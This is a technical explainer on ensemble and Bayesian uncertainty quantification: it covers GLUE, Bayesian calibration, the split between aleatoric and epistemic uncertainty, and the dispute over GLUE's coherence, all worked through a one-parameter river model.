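# Ensemble and Bayesian methods for the uncertainty of model predictions: GLUE, Bayesian calibration, Bayesian neural networks and test-time dropout

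## What has to be quantified, and a small example to test each method on

Scientists and engineers often predict with fitted models, which are equations or computer programs whose adjustable numbers (the parameters) they have tuned until the output matches past observations. Fitting usually gives one best value for each parameter, and so one prediction for each new case. But other parameter values, and sometimes quite different equations, match the same observations nearly as well. In ensemble and Bayesian methods, the modeller keeps a set of such models, called an ensemble, often with a weight on each, and uses the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

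The single best value can change with the score the modeller chooses for the fit, with the type and period of the data, and with the equations themselves, as the hydrologist Keith Beven pointed out in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment* (2002). Many different models often agree with the same record, which hydrologists call equifinality. Longer records help somewhat, but in Beven's experience they do not remove the problem, and more realistic equations can make it worse because they add parameters that the data cannot determine individually. *Selecting fitted models under epistemic uncertainty using a stochastic process on quantile functions* (René and Longtin, 2025) describes a similar case in neuroscience, in which Prinz and colleagues searched a grid of parameter values for a model of the nerve circuit that produces a rhythm in the lobster's digestive system. They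 found thousands of distinct combinations that reproduced the chosen features of the recordings.

The methods come from three fields. In hydrology, Beven and Binley (1992) introduced GLUE (generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation) in *The future of distributed models*. GLUE uses a simulator, a program that turns inputs and parameter values into predictions, and allows that several parameter sets may be equally likely for the same catchment, the land that drains into a river. Statisticians who study computer experiments took up Bayesian calibration after Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) published *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, whose test cases included a radiation release at Tomsk. In their predictions, Kennedy and O'Hagan allow for the uncertainty that remains in the fitted parameters and also try to correct for the simulator's inadequacy.

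The other methods come from machine learning. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution on a network's weights, to MacKay in 1992 and Neal in 1995. They date test-time dropout (switching off random parts of a network while it predicts) to 2016 and ensembles of separately trained deep networks to 2017. René and Longtin observe that these approaches all represent lack of knowledge as a distribution over models and average the predictions over it.

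### A river with one parameter

A simulator with a single parameter is enough to compare the methods, since its exact answer takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that the flow y in a river is proportional to the rain x that fell on its catchment:

y = θx + noise

The parameter θ is the share of the rain that reaches the river. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a known standard deviation of 0.2. The data are invented and the units arbitrary. The fit uses four observations (x, y): (1, 0.7), (2, 0.8), (3, 1.7) and (4, 1.9).

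Adding up the squared differences between observed and predicted flow gives

S(θ) = 0.13 + 30(θ − 0.5)²

The 30 is the sum of the squared x values, 1 + 4 + 9 + 16. The best value is θ = 0.5, and a misfit of 0.13 remains even there because no straight line through the origin passes through all four points. At θ = 0.45 or θ = 0.55, the typical miss (the root mean square error) is 0.23 instead of 0.18, too small an increase to rule out either value. But at x = 5, a heavier rain than any in the data, the predicted flow is 2.25 for θ = 0.45, 2.5 for θ = 0.5 and 2.75 for θ = 0.55.

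### Where the errors come from

The best-fit prediction of 2.5 can be wrong for several unrelated reasons. The flow scatters around θx from one storm to the next, so the prediction would have a typical error of 0.2 even if θ were known exactly. θ is also uncertain because it is estimated from four noisy points.

The proportional law may also be false. Soaked ground sheds more of its rain, so flow may rise faster than rainfall in a wet spell, and then no value of θ is right. Such a model is misspecified. René and Longtin use a well-known case from physics as a test. The Rayleigh–Jeans formula for the radiation of a hot body agrees with observation at infrared and longer wavelengths but breaks down at shorter ones, so someone with only infrared data would not detect the error.

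Errors in the input data are harder to notice. Suppose the rain gauge catches only 80% of the rain and the true share θ is 0.4. The fit still gives θ = 0.5, because the high θ compensates for the low readings, and the predictions stay good as long as the same gauge supplies the input. With an accurate gauge, the predictions would be 25% too high.

The uncertainty from these errors is either aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from random variation and remains even if the model is exactly right. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, whether about parameters, equations or errors in the data. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of a person who speaks no Swahili and may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as about the next toss of a coin. The person can look up the word in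 a dictionary and learn that it means "head", but can't look up the result of the toss.

In the river example, the storm-to-storm scatter is aleatoric and all other uncertainty is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into "approximation uncertainty", the gap between the fitted model and the best model of the same type, and "model uncertainty", doubt about the type itself. Data from a thousand more storms would remove almost all the doubt about θ but would not correct a wrong equation.

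The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Part of the scatter of 0.2 may reflect how wet the soil was before each storm. If so, adding soil moisture as a second input would let the model explain some of the "irreducible" noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar case, in which two overlapping classes separate cleanly when one more feature is added. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the split is a modelling convention, not an intrinsic property of the data. That seems right, and it means that an aleatoric figure always depends on the choice of inputs and equations.

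### From likelihood to posterior

Bayesian methods express what is known about θ as a probability distribution and revise it in the light of data. The revision needs a likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, seen as a function of the parameters. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.2 the likelihood is proportional to

exp(−S(θ) / (2 × 0.2²))

so a larger squared error means a smaller likelihood, and the penalty grows quickly:

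| θ | Squared error S(θ) | Likelihood, relative to θ = 0.5 | Predicted flow at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.205 | 0.39 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.130 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.205 | 0.39 | 2.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.430 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

A likelihood is a statement about the data and does not yet say how probable any θ is. For that the modeller must also supply a prior, the probability distribution over the parameters before the data come in. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution after the data. With D standing for the data,

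p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The right side is the likelihood times the prior, divided by the evidence p(D), which does not depend on θ and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The simplest prior for the river is flat, giving every θ the same weight. The posterior then has the same shape as the likelihood, which here is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2/√30 = 0.0365. About 95% of the probability lies between 0.43 and 0.57. The flat prior is unrealistic because it also allows a negative share of the rain, or a share above one. This does no harm here because 0 and 1 both lie more than 13 standard deviations from the mean.

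A modeller with experience of similar catchments might prefer a normal prior with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.05. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the general rule for models of this kind. With one parameter, the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the prior and the data add up, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the best fit, weighted by precision. The prior contributes a precision of 400 and the data 30/0.04 = 750, so the posterior mean moves to 0.465 and the posterior standard deviation falls to 0.029. With four data points, the prior still visibly affects the result. The flat-prior result is the reference answer for the example.

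### From posterior to prediction

What a user of the model wants is the flow in the next heavy rain, and θ matters only on the way there. The predictive distribution is the distribution of a new observation after averaging over the parameters:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Each θ gives its own prediction, and the integral averages these predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its θ. Gillis and Trappenberg call this by its usual name, Bayesian model averaging. For most simulators and all but the simplest neural networks, the integral can't be computed exactly, so a weighted sum over a finite ensemble replaces it. Much of the difference between the methods is in how they choose the ensemble members and the weights.

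The variance of the predictive distribution splits into two parts. Write μ(θ) for the mean prediction under a given θ, and m for the average of μ(θ) over the posterior. The distance of a new observation from m is then

y − m = (y − μ(θ)) + (μ(θ) − m)

Squaring this and averaging yields the average square of each bracket plus a cross term. The cross term vanishes, because the noise averages to zero whatever the value of θ. What remains is the law of total variance:

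total variance = average noise variance + variance of the mean predictions

The average noise variance is the aleatoric part. The other term, the disagreement between the models, serves as the epistemic part. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising this use of the law in 2018.

At x = 5 the noise variance is 0.04. The predictions 5θ have a standard deviation of 5 × 0.0365 = 0.183, so their variance is 0.033. The two variances add to 0.073, and the square root of this total, 0.271, is the standard deviation of the predictive distribution. It is well below 0.183 + 0.2 because standard deviations do not add. A 95% interval for the next flow runs from about 1.97 to 3.03, around the prediction of 2.5.

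Whether the parameter or the noise contributes more to the uncertainty of a prediction depends on x. At x = 1 the parameter contributes a standard deviation of only 0.037, compared with 0.2 from the noise. Its contribution grows in proportion to x and exceeds the noise at about x = 5.5, so uncertainty about θ becomes important when extrapolating. More data reduce only the parameter's contribution. With ten observations at each of the four x values instead of one, that contribution would drop from 0.183 to 0.058 at x = 5, while the noise would stay at 0.2.

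A small ensemble of the three values 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 gives roughly the same answer. Their likelihoods, scaled to sum to one, give weights of 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22. The weighted predictions at x = 5 have a standard deviation of 0.166, against the exact 0.183. The ensemble slightly underestimates the uncertainty because it has no members in the tails.

This shortfall is mild, and adding members would fix it, but adding members cannot fix an omission that they all share. Every model in the example is a straight line through the origin, so if the real relation bends upwards, they all miss the bend and their disagreement does not reflect it. With more data, the posterior would keep narrowing around the best straight line. The members' disagreement also leaves out the error from the faulty rain gauge, because they all share it. "Epistemic uncertainty" can therefore refer to a broad idea or to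 a much narrower number. In machine learning, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), the term usually refers to uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, which does not include the possibility that the equations are wrong.

### Loss, risk and four points kept aside

An interval around one prediction describes the uncertainty of that prediction rather than the overall quality of the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a medical test, in which the patient cares more about how reliable the result is in her own case than about the test's average reliability. Someone choosing between two models needs to know their average reliability.

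That average starts from a loss, a number that scores one prediction against one observation. One common loss is the squared error (y − θx)². Another is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observation, which also penalises a model for stating too much or too little uncertainty. The risk is the expected loss of a model on new data. Nobody has all possible new data, so the modeller estimates the risk with the empirical risk, the average loss over a finite set of observations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compute it on the training data. René and Longtin insist on separate data for comparing models, because a model can overfit, that is, adapt to accidents of the data used to fit it.

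In the river example, the average squared error on the four fitting points at θ = 0.5 is 0.13/4 = 0.0325. The noise alone has a variance of 0.04, so even a model with the true θ has a risk of 0.04 under squared error. The fitted model's error on these points is below the lowest possible risk because the fit has followed some of the noise.

The example therefore includes four observations held out of every fit: (1, 0.7), (2, 1.1), (3, 1.8) and (4, 2.6). The model with θ = 0.5 predicts 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, which is too low at every point and by 0.6 at the last. Its empirical risk on these points is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36)/4 = 0.125, about three times the noise floor and nearly four times its value on the fitting data. Four points are too few to tell whether the cause is bad luck, a true θ above 0.5 or a relation that bends upwards. It is also unclear how far off 0.125 itself might be,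 and none of the methods, as normally used, gives an error bar for it.

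## Running GLUE on a hydrological model

The likelihood in the river example assumes that the noise is normal with a known standard deviation of 0.2. Hydrologists seldom know that much about the errors of a catchment model. Gauges misread the rain, the equations simplify how water moves through the soil, and an error in one storm carries over to the next through the simulated soil moisture. GLUE does not require a statistical description of these errors. The modeller runs the model with many parameter sets, scores each run against the observations, discards the poor ones and combines the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to those that scored better.

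GLUE grew out of a sensitivity analysis method that Hornberger, Spear and Young developed around 1980. In their method, the modeller draws parameter sets at random, runs the model with each, and sorts the runs into those that behave like the real system, called "behavioural", and those that do not. The modeller then compares each parameter's values in the two groups. If they are similar, the parameter has little influence on whether the model behaves like the real system. GLUE keeps the sampling and sorting, and uses the behavioural runs to make predictions.

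### Equifinality

Many models usually remain after the sorting. Beven (2005) argues in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* that in environmental modelling, many models normally fit the same data, which he calls equifinality. Errors in the data and the model make the remaining models hard to reject, so he thinks an assessment of uncertainty should include all of them. Beven took the word from the study of landforms, where different processes and histories can produce similar hills, and from von Bertalanffy's *General Systems Theory* (1968).

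The faulty rain gauge is the simplest case. With a correction factor g for the gauge, the river model becomes y = θgx. A share θ of 0.4 with a correction of 1.25 predicts the same flows as a share of 0.5 with no correction (g = 1), because only the product θg affects the result. Measuring more storms with the same gauge would not show which pair of values is right, but adding a second, accurate gauge would.

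Catchment models have this problem on a larger scale because they have many parameters. Beven argues that even a perfect model would show equifinality if its inputs, starting conditions and the measured flows contained errors. He illustrates the point with "dotty plots", in which each dot shows one run's score against its value for one parameter. A single sharp peak would mean that the data determine the parameter, but studies of many environmental models have found good scores over a wide range of values.

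Some modellers disagree with the conclusion Beven draws from such plots. Duan and colleagues at the University of Arizona found a similar scatter of good fits in 1992, and the Arizona group responded by looking for better ways to find the optimum. Modellers of that school treat the many good fits as an obstacle to finding the one right parameter set. Beven replies that this optimum is itself unstable. A modeller who prefers the optimum can check its stability by fitting two halves of a record separately and comparing the best parameter sets.

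### The procedure

Beven and Binley set out GLUE for a single simulator, and the same steps serve for several at once:

1. Choose a range for each parameter. Modellers usually treat all values in the range as equally probable, since they often know only which values are physically possible.
2. Draw a large number of parameter sets at random from these ranges. Each set contains a value for every parameter, so the method tests combinations and does not vary one parameter at a time.
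3. Run the simulator with each set over a period that has observations.
4. Score each run against the observations. The score is called a likelihood measure and can be any number that rises with the quality of the fit, whether or not it is the probability of the data.
5. Set a threshold, and give zero weight to every set that scores below it. The sets that remain are the behavioural ones.
6. Divide each remaining score by the sum of the remaining scores, so that the weights add up to one.
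7. To predict, run the simulator with every behavioural set. At each time step, sort the simulated flows from lowest to highest and add up their weights in that order. The flow at which the running total reaches 5% is the lower prediction limit, and the flow at which it reaches 95% is the upper one.

The 5% and 95% limits are a convention, and modellers choose the threshold in different ways. Some keep every run whose score is within a set distance of the best one. More often they keep a fixed percentage of all runs, according to *Generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) using adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling* (Blasone, Vrugt and colleagues, 2008). Modellers usually take the median of the weighted flows as the single best prediction. In that paper's tests on artificial data, the median generally fitted better than the best individual run.

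Step 7 is done separately for each time step, so different parameter sets can supply the limits at different times. A set that drains the soil slowly may give the lowest flood peak and, a week later, the highest flow. Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, count this as an advantage because the distribution of the predictions can change shape over time. They also say that the procedure handles errors in the equations and the input "implicitly". GLUE in this form adds no error term to the simulated flows. Each parameter set's predictions contain its own errors, and the modeller relies on these being similar in kind to its past errors.

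### The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

The most common score in hydrology is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which compares the squared errors of the simulation with the variation in the observations:

E = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

Both sums run over all the observations. A perfect simulation has an efficiency of 1. An efficiency of 0 means the simulation does no better than always predicting the mean observed flow, and a negative efficiency means it does worse. The score has no lower bound. Because the formula squares the errors, a few large floods can dominate the result.

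Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, trace the score to 1970 and attribute its dominance partly to social factors, as hydrologists adopted the habits of their field. Its use is still disputed. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, accept as valid the concern that the efficiency mixes a model's accuracy with the river's variability. In the river example, the model with θ = 0.5 has an efficiency of 0.88. If the same errors, in units of flow, occurred in a river whose flows varied half as much, the efficiency would be 0.54. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore accept the model in the first river and reject it in the second.

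### The river example

The four observed flows have a mean of 1.275, and their squared differences from the mean sum to 1.1275. Suppose the modeller tries five evenly spaced values of θ from 0.3 to 0.7 and sets the threshold at an efficiency of 0.5.

| θ | Squared error S(θ) | Efficiency | Weight | Predicted flow at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.33 | −0.18 | discarded | – |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
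| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | −0.18 | discarded | – |

The running total of the weights is 0.29 at a flow of 2.0, 0.71 at 2.5 and 1.00 at 3.0. It first exceeds 5% at 2.0, 50% at 2.5 and 95% at 3.0, so the prediction limits are 2.0 and 3.0 and the median is 2.5.

Three members give a crude distribution, but here sampling many thousands of values of θ hardly changes the limits, which become 1.98 and 3.02.

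The Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gave the simulated flow 5θ a standard deviation of 0.183. The three weighted predictions use the same data and equation but have a standard deviation of 0.38, about twice as large, because they are scored differently. The normal likelihood of θ = 0.4 is only 0.02 times that of θ = 0.5, whereas the efficiency gives θ = 0.4 a weight 0.70 times that of θ = 0.5. Values that the likelihood nearly rules out therefore still count heavily in GLUE.

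The limits also depend on the threshold. With a large sample, a threshold of 0 widens them to about 1.8 and 3.2, and a threshold of 0.7 narrows them to about 2.1 and 2.9. In the sample of five, a threshold of 0.7 leaves only θ = 0.5, so both limits are 2.5, which would wrongly suggest that the prediction is certain.

### Adding new data

When data from a new storm or another type of measurement arrive, the modeller scores every parameter set on them and updates its weight. Beven and Binley do this with Bayes' rule, using the old weight as the prior, multiplying it by the new score, and rescaling the products to sum to one. The order in which the data arrive does not affect the result. A set that scores zero once keeps a weight of zero, however well it does afterwards.

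That is harsh if the fault lay in the new data. GLUE therefore offers other rules, two of them from fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of membership between 0 and 1 instead of probabilities. The modeller can take a weighted average of the two scores (weighted addition), the smaller of them (fuzzy intersection) or the larger (fuzzy union). Suppose that a second, invented record puts θ = 0.4 below the threshold, so that it scores 0, and gives θ = 0.5 an efficiency of 0.6 and θ = 0.6 an efficiency of 0.8. The rules then lead to these weights:

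| Rule | θ = 0.4 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Weighted addition, equal shares | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Fuzzy intersection | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fuzzy union | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Multiplication and intersection drop θ = 0.4, which raises the lower prediction limit at x = 5 from 2.0 to 2.5. Under the other rules, the limit stays at 2.0. Freer and Beven list the rule for combining evidence among the choices that a GLUE user has to state explicitly, so that others can examine it.

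When the score is an efficiency, the result of multiplying scores also depends on whether the modeller uses the whole record at once or one part after another. A true likelihood for independent errors gives the same answer either way. Over all four observations, θ = 0.5 has an efficiency of 0.88, but over the first two it scores −15 and over the last two −1.5, because the flows within each pair are nearly equal and their mean predicts them better than the model does. A modeller who updated pair by pair would reject the best parameter set in the sample. This case is extreme, since real records have far more than two points per period, but a season with little variation in flow can have the same effect.

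### The Gwy catchment

Beven and Binley demonstrated GLUE on the Gwy, an upland catchment at Plynlimon in Wales, with data from four storms. They used the Institute of Hydrology Distributed Model, which computes how water moves down hillslopes to the stream, through the soil and over the surface. It is "distributed" because it treats different parts of the catchment separately. They varied four parameters: how easily saturated soil lets water through, how much water the soil can hold, how dry it is when the storm begins, and how much the surface slows water running over it.

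In 1992, Beven and Binley had only enough computing power for 500 runs, even on a parallel computer. To make better use of them, they replaced low-scoring parameter sets with new ones derived from neighbouring sets. Vrugt and Beven (2017), in *Embracing Equifinality with Efficiency*, judge that this method lacked statistical rigour.

Beven and Binley repeated the study in 2014 with 500,000 runs and a wider choice of likelihood measures. In four dimensions, 500 points are as dense as a grid with fewer than five values per parameter, and 500,000 are as dense as one with only about 27. After 500 runs, a poor fit could mean that good parameter sets lay between the sampled ones. This is much harder to believe after 500,000 runs with only four parameters. Beven and Binley concluded that there were good reasons to reject the model for these data. They called this a positive result for research,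 since it creates a demand for better models or better data, and asked whether it is ethical to base decisions on a model after finding evidence against it.

### The cost of sampling

Four parameters are few compared with the fourteen in the version of the Sacramento model that Vrugt and Beven tested. The US National Weather Service uses this model for flood forecasts. A grid with only five values for each parameter would need about six billion runs. Random sampling does not need a full grid, but it also needs more runs as parameters are added, because the share of the parameter space that gives acceptable runs tends to shrink. In one study that Vrugt and Beven cite for this problem, Iorgulescu and colleagues (2005) ran their model two billion times and accepted 216 parameter sets, about one in nine million.

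Vrugt and Beven compared random sampling with an adaptive method that uses earlier runs to decide where to sample next. Their algorithm is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, in which each new point starts from the previous one. It runs several chains at once and uses the difference between the positions of other chains to propose a move for each chain, so the moves adapt to the shape of the region where good parameter sets lie. It then runs the simulator and counts how many observations the run matches within limits the modeller has set in advance, called limits of acceptability. The chain moves if the count is at least as high as at its current position.

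The first test used 25 days of artificial flow data and a model with only two parameters. Random sampling still found just 28 acceptable sets in 20,000 draws (0.14%), while about 33% of the points the adaptive method proposed were acceptable. The two parameters compensate for each other, so their acceptable values have a correlation of −0.93 and form a thin diagonal strip that random points mostly miss. In a test with soil moisture from a field near Jülich in Germany and six unknown parameters, random sampling accepted 47 of 10,000 sets (0.47%) and the adaptive method about 15%. These percentages overstate the gain somewhat, because neighbouring points in a chain are similar and so carry less information than the same number of independent draws. The chains also need a warm-up, which took roughly 2,000 runs in the first test.

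Poor sampling can lead to a wrong verdict on the model. If the river example had used only two values of θ, 0.3 and 0.7, instead of five, both would have failed the threshold, and the modeller would have rejected an equation that reaches an efficiency of 0.88. Sampling also affected the results when Vrugt and Beven tested the Sacramento model on ten years of daily flows from the Leaf River in Mississippi. The best of 100,000 random parameter sets matched 2,401 daily flows within the limits, while the adaptive method found sets that matched about 2,800, or 76% of the record. The verdict was the same with both methods, because the criterion required a match on every day and neither sample came near that.

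Adaptive sampling helps more when the score separates good runs sharply from bad ones. Blasone and colleagues compared an earlier adaptive algorithm with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and samples randomly within every slice. Their score had an exponent N, and a larger N penalised errors more heavily. With N = 1 and a five-parameter model, the best run scored 0.980 with the adaptive algorithm and 0.978 with Latin hypercube sampling. With N = 100 and fourteen parameters, the best scores were 0.168 and 0.047. A GLUE user with a lenient score therefore loses little by sampling at random, at least in a model with few parameters.

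Vrugt and Beven note that GLUE users have made little use of the 2008 method, although its code was available. They also concede that an adaptive sampler can miss a separate region of good parameter sets if none of its chains starts in a suitable place. In *DREAM(LoAX)*, Wu, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) still name the low efficiency of random sampling as one of two main obstacles to this form of GLUE. They extend Vrugt and Beven's algorithm to models that also simulate tracers, substances that reveal the path of the water.

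### What the prediction limits mean

The 5% and 95% limits are weighted quantiles of the simulated flows, so runs between them hold 90% of the total weight. The weights depend on the chosen parameter ranges, score, threshold and sample, and the limits need not contain 90% of future observations. Statisticians have criticised GLUE for this, and for its informal likelihood measures, since the 1990s.

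In the river example, the actual coverage of the 90% limits is far below 90% for light rain and well above it for heavy rain. At x = 1, the three behavioural values of θ predict flows of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. One of the four observations used for the fit, the flow of 0.7 at x = 1, lies outside them. If the true θ is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 38% of new flows at x = 1 would fall within the limits. At x = 5 the limits are five times as wide and the noise is the same, so about 99% would.

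Blasone and colleagues tried to fix this by adjusting the threshold until the limits contained about 90% of the observations in the calibration period. About 20 of 20,000 runs were enough for the most accurate median, but limits with the right coverage needed many more, including worse ones. These limits were unrealistically wide, above all for low flows in the Sacramento model. Blasone and colleagues attribute this to the way GLUE assigns all errors to the parameters. To cover an error in the rainfall data, the modeller has to accept parameter sets that fit badly everywhere. Adjusting the threshold also ensures the right coverage only for the calibration period.

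Beven defends GLUE by arguing that a formal statistical method can give the probability of an observation only if the model structure and the assumed distribution of the errors are right, which he considers rare outside artificial tests. This is a good reason to distrust a formal 90% interval whose assumptions nobody has checked, but it does not make the GLUE limits a formal 90% interval. Vrugt and Beven endorse the proposal that every uncertainty analysis should come with an "audit trail" of its assumptions, so that users can see which choices produced the limits.

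## Choosing and defending the score used in GLUE

Hydrologists have argued longer about the score than about any other choice in such an audit trail. The modeller can use an informal score, such as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or a formal likelihood, which requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. With an informal score, the modeller avoids that assumption but has no rule for how much a misfit should count against a parameter set.

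### Two ways to weight the same runs

In the river example, three of the five values of θ passed the threshold. Their weights depend strongly on the score, and the difference grows if four more storms happen to bring exactly the same rain and flow as the first four:

| θ | Efficiency, 4 storms | Normal likelihood, 4 storms | Efficiency, 8 storms | Normal likelihood, 8 storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
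| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.022 | 0.29 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.955 | 0.42 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.022 | 0.29 | 0.0006 |

The efficiency is one minus a ratio of two sums. Repeating the data doubles both sums, so the weights based on the efficiency do not change. The relative likelihood of two parameter sets depends on the difference between their sums of squared errors, which also doubles. Between θ = 0.4 and the best set, θ = 0.5, this difference is 0.30 for four storms and 0.60 for eight. The likelihood of θ = 0.4 relative to the best set therefore falls from exp(−0.30/0.08) = 0.024 to exp(−0.60/0.08) = 0.0006.

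Three values are too few to represent the formal weights, because about 83% of the posterior lies between 0.45 and 0.55, where the grid has only one member. On a fine grid with the formal weights, the simulated flow at x = 5 has a standard deviation of 0.183 after four storms and 0.129 after eight. With GLUE on a fine grid, it is 0.32 after both four and eight storms.

Whether the second four storms should change the weights depends on their errors. If the errors are independent from storm to storm, eight storms carry twice as much information as four, and the likelihood weights are correct. If the second four storms are accidental copies of the first four, they add no information, and the unchanged GLUE weights are correct. Real records fall between these cases because errors carry over from one time step to the next, and much of the dispute over GLUE is about how much information such records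 contain.

According to Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues (2008), in *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?*, the most common informal measure is the inverse error variance (one divided by the variance of the model's errors) raised to a power T, which the modeller chooses. With T = 0 all runs get the same weight, and with a very large T only the best run counts.

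If the errors are independent and normal, and the modeller averages over their unknown standard deviation with the usual uninformative prior, the likelihood of n observations is proportional to the inverse error variance raised to the power n/2. Formal theory therefore gives T = n/2, which is 2 for four storms, 4 for eight, and about 913 for five years of daily flows. GLUE users normally set T = 1, which weights the runs as if the record contained two independent observations, whatever its length.

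### The charge of incoherence

Mantovan and Todini (2006), in *Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment*, argued that GLUE is incoherent as a form of Bayesian inference and therefore has a reduced capacity to "learn" from observations. Coherence here means that the posterior does not depend on how the data are grouped. A true likelihood has this property, and under it each independent observation adds information. The efficiency has neither property, as the updates on pairs of storms and the repeated storms showed.

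The effect grows with the length of the record. A hundred storms with the same pattern as the first four would shrink the formal standard deviation of the simulated flow at x = 5 from 0.183 to 0.037, but the GLUE limits would stay near 2.0 and 3.0. A modeller who looked only at the GLUE result would conclude that the data are too weak to distinguish θ = 0.4 from θ = 0.6, when the limitation is in the score. On this view, some of the equifinality that GLUE users report comes from the method rather than the catchment.

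The critics also objected to what GLUE's limits describe. Todini, Martina and Mantovan (2007), in *Predictive probability assessment in hydrological modelling using a formal Bayesian inferential approach*, distinguish uncertainty about the future flow, given the model's forecast, from uncertainty about the forecast itself. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a valley needs to know how uncertain the future flow is. The spread of GLUE's simulated flows describes the uncertainty of the forecast, and it can be small even when the model is consistently wrong.

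Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008), in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, tested both objections on a problem with a known answer. They used a linear rainfall–runoff model, so calibration becomes a linear regression, which has exact formulas for the uncertainty of the parameters and of new observations. GLUE with an informal score generally did not reproduce either uncertainty.

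The river example is also a linear regression, so it allows the same comparison. With a known noise of 0.2 and a flat prior, the 90% intervals are:

| Rain x | Exact interval for the average flow θx | Exact interval for a new flow | GLUE limits, efficiency above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 5 | 2.20 to 2.80 | 2.05 to 2.95 | 1.98 to 3.02 |

For the average flow, the GLUE limits are too wide at both values of x. For a new flow, they are close to the exact interval at x = 5, but only by coincidence, because the limits change with the threshold.

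Stedinger and colleagues object to the freedom to choose any score in GLUE, not to the procedure itself. They judge that a score that ignores how the errors are distributed gives arbitrary results that scientists should not use. If the modeller weights the runs with a valid likelihood and adds the random error to the simulated flows, GLUE gives intervals that agree with the standard ones. In the river example, that means drawing many values of θ, weighting each by the normal likelihood, and adding to each flow a random number with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives the middle column of the table.

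### Errors that do not average out

Beven, Smith and Freer (2007) were the first to reply, pointing out in *Comment on "Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment"* that Mantovan and Todini had worked with a hypothetical case in which the exact form of the errors was known. Mantovan and Todini used that knowledge in the formal analysis but not in the GLUE analysis. When Beven, Smith and Freer included similar prior knowledge in GLUE, its results were as coherent as the formal ones. They regard formal Bayesian inference as a special case of GLUE for modellers who are prepared to make very strong assumptions about the errors.

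The two sides agree on this, and other work supports it. *Estimation and propagation of parametric uncertainty* compares calibration methods on a model of dissolved oxygen in a stream. GLUE and the Metropolis algorithm, a standard Markov chain method for formal inference, converge to the same parameter distributions when the data are idealised.

The main disagreement is about data whose errors have no known form. Beven (2012), in *Causal models as multiple working hypotheses about environmental processes*, explains why he expects such errors in hydrology. Rain gauges are sparse, so the error in a storm's measured rainfall depends on the storm's type, position and path. This error has a nonlinear effect on the simulated flow, because wet soil responds to extra rain differently from dry soil. The observed flows contain errors too. Hydrologists usually measure the water level and convert it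 to a flow using a curve fitted to a few velocity measurements, which they often have to extrapolate for floods.

A statistician can answer that error models may include bias, changing variance and correlation over time. Beven accepts this, but he also expects errors that are inconsistent from one period to the next and do not settle into a stable distribution within the length of a real record. A pattern might appear in a much longer record than the modeller has.

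A formal likelihood overstates the information in the data when the errors are of this kind. In *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, Beven, Smith and Freer (2008) made relatively minor changes to Mantovan and Todini's example so that the assumed error model was wrong. The formal analysis then produced "well-defined but incorrect parameter distributions".

The faulty rain gauge, which led to a fit of 0.5 for a true θ of 0.4, has the same effect. The true value lies 2.7 posterior standard deviations from the estimate after four storms and 13.7 after a hundred similar storms, because each new storm narrows the formal posterior around the wrong value. GLUE with the efficiency still gives θ = 0.4 a weight of 0.29, but it gives the same weight to θ = 0.6, which is further from the truth than the best fit is. This spread of weights would protect against a gauge error in either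 direction, but it would not narrow with more storms even if the gauge were accurate.

Beven, Smith and Freer also propose a compromise on coherence. They argue that input and structural errors prevent it from holding for single observations, but that it can hold for blocks of data. A modeller might give each season one score and multiply the scores. The choice of block then expresses the modeller's belief about how much information the data contain. The proposal rightly leaves this judgement to the modeller, but it gives no rule for the size of the block.

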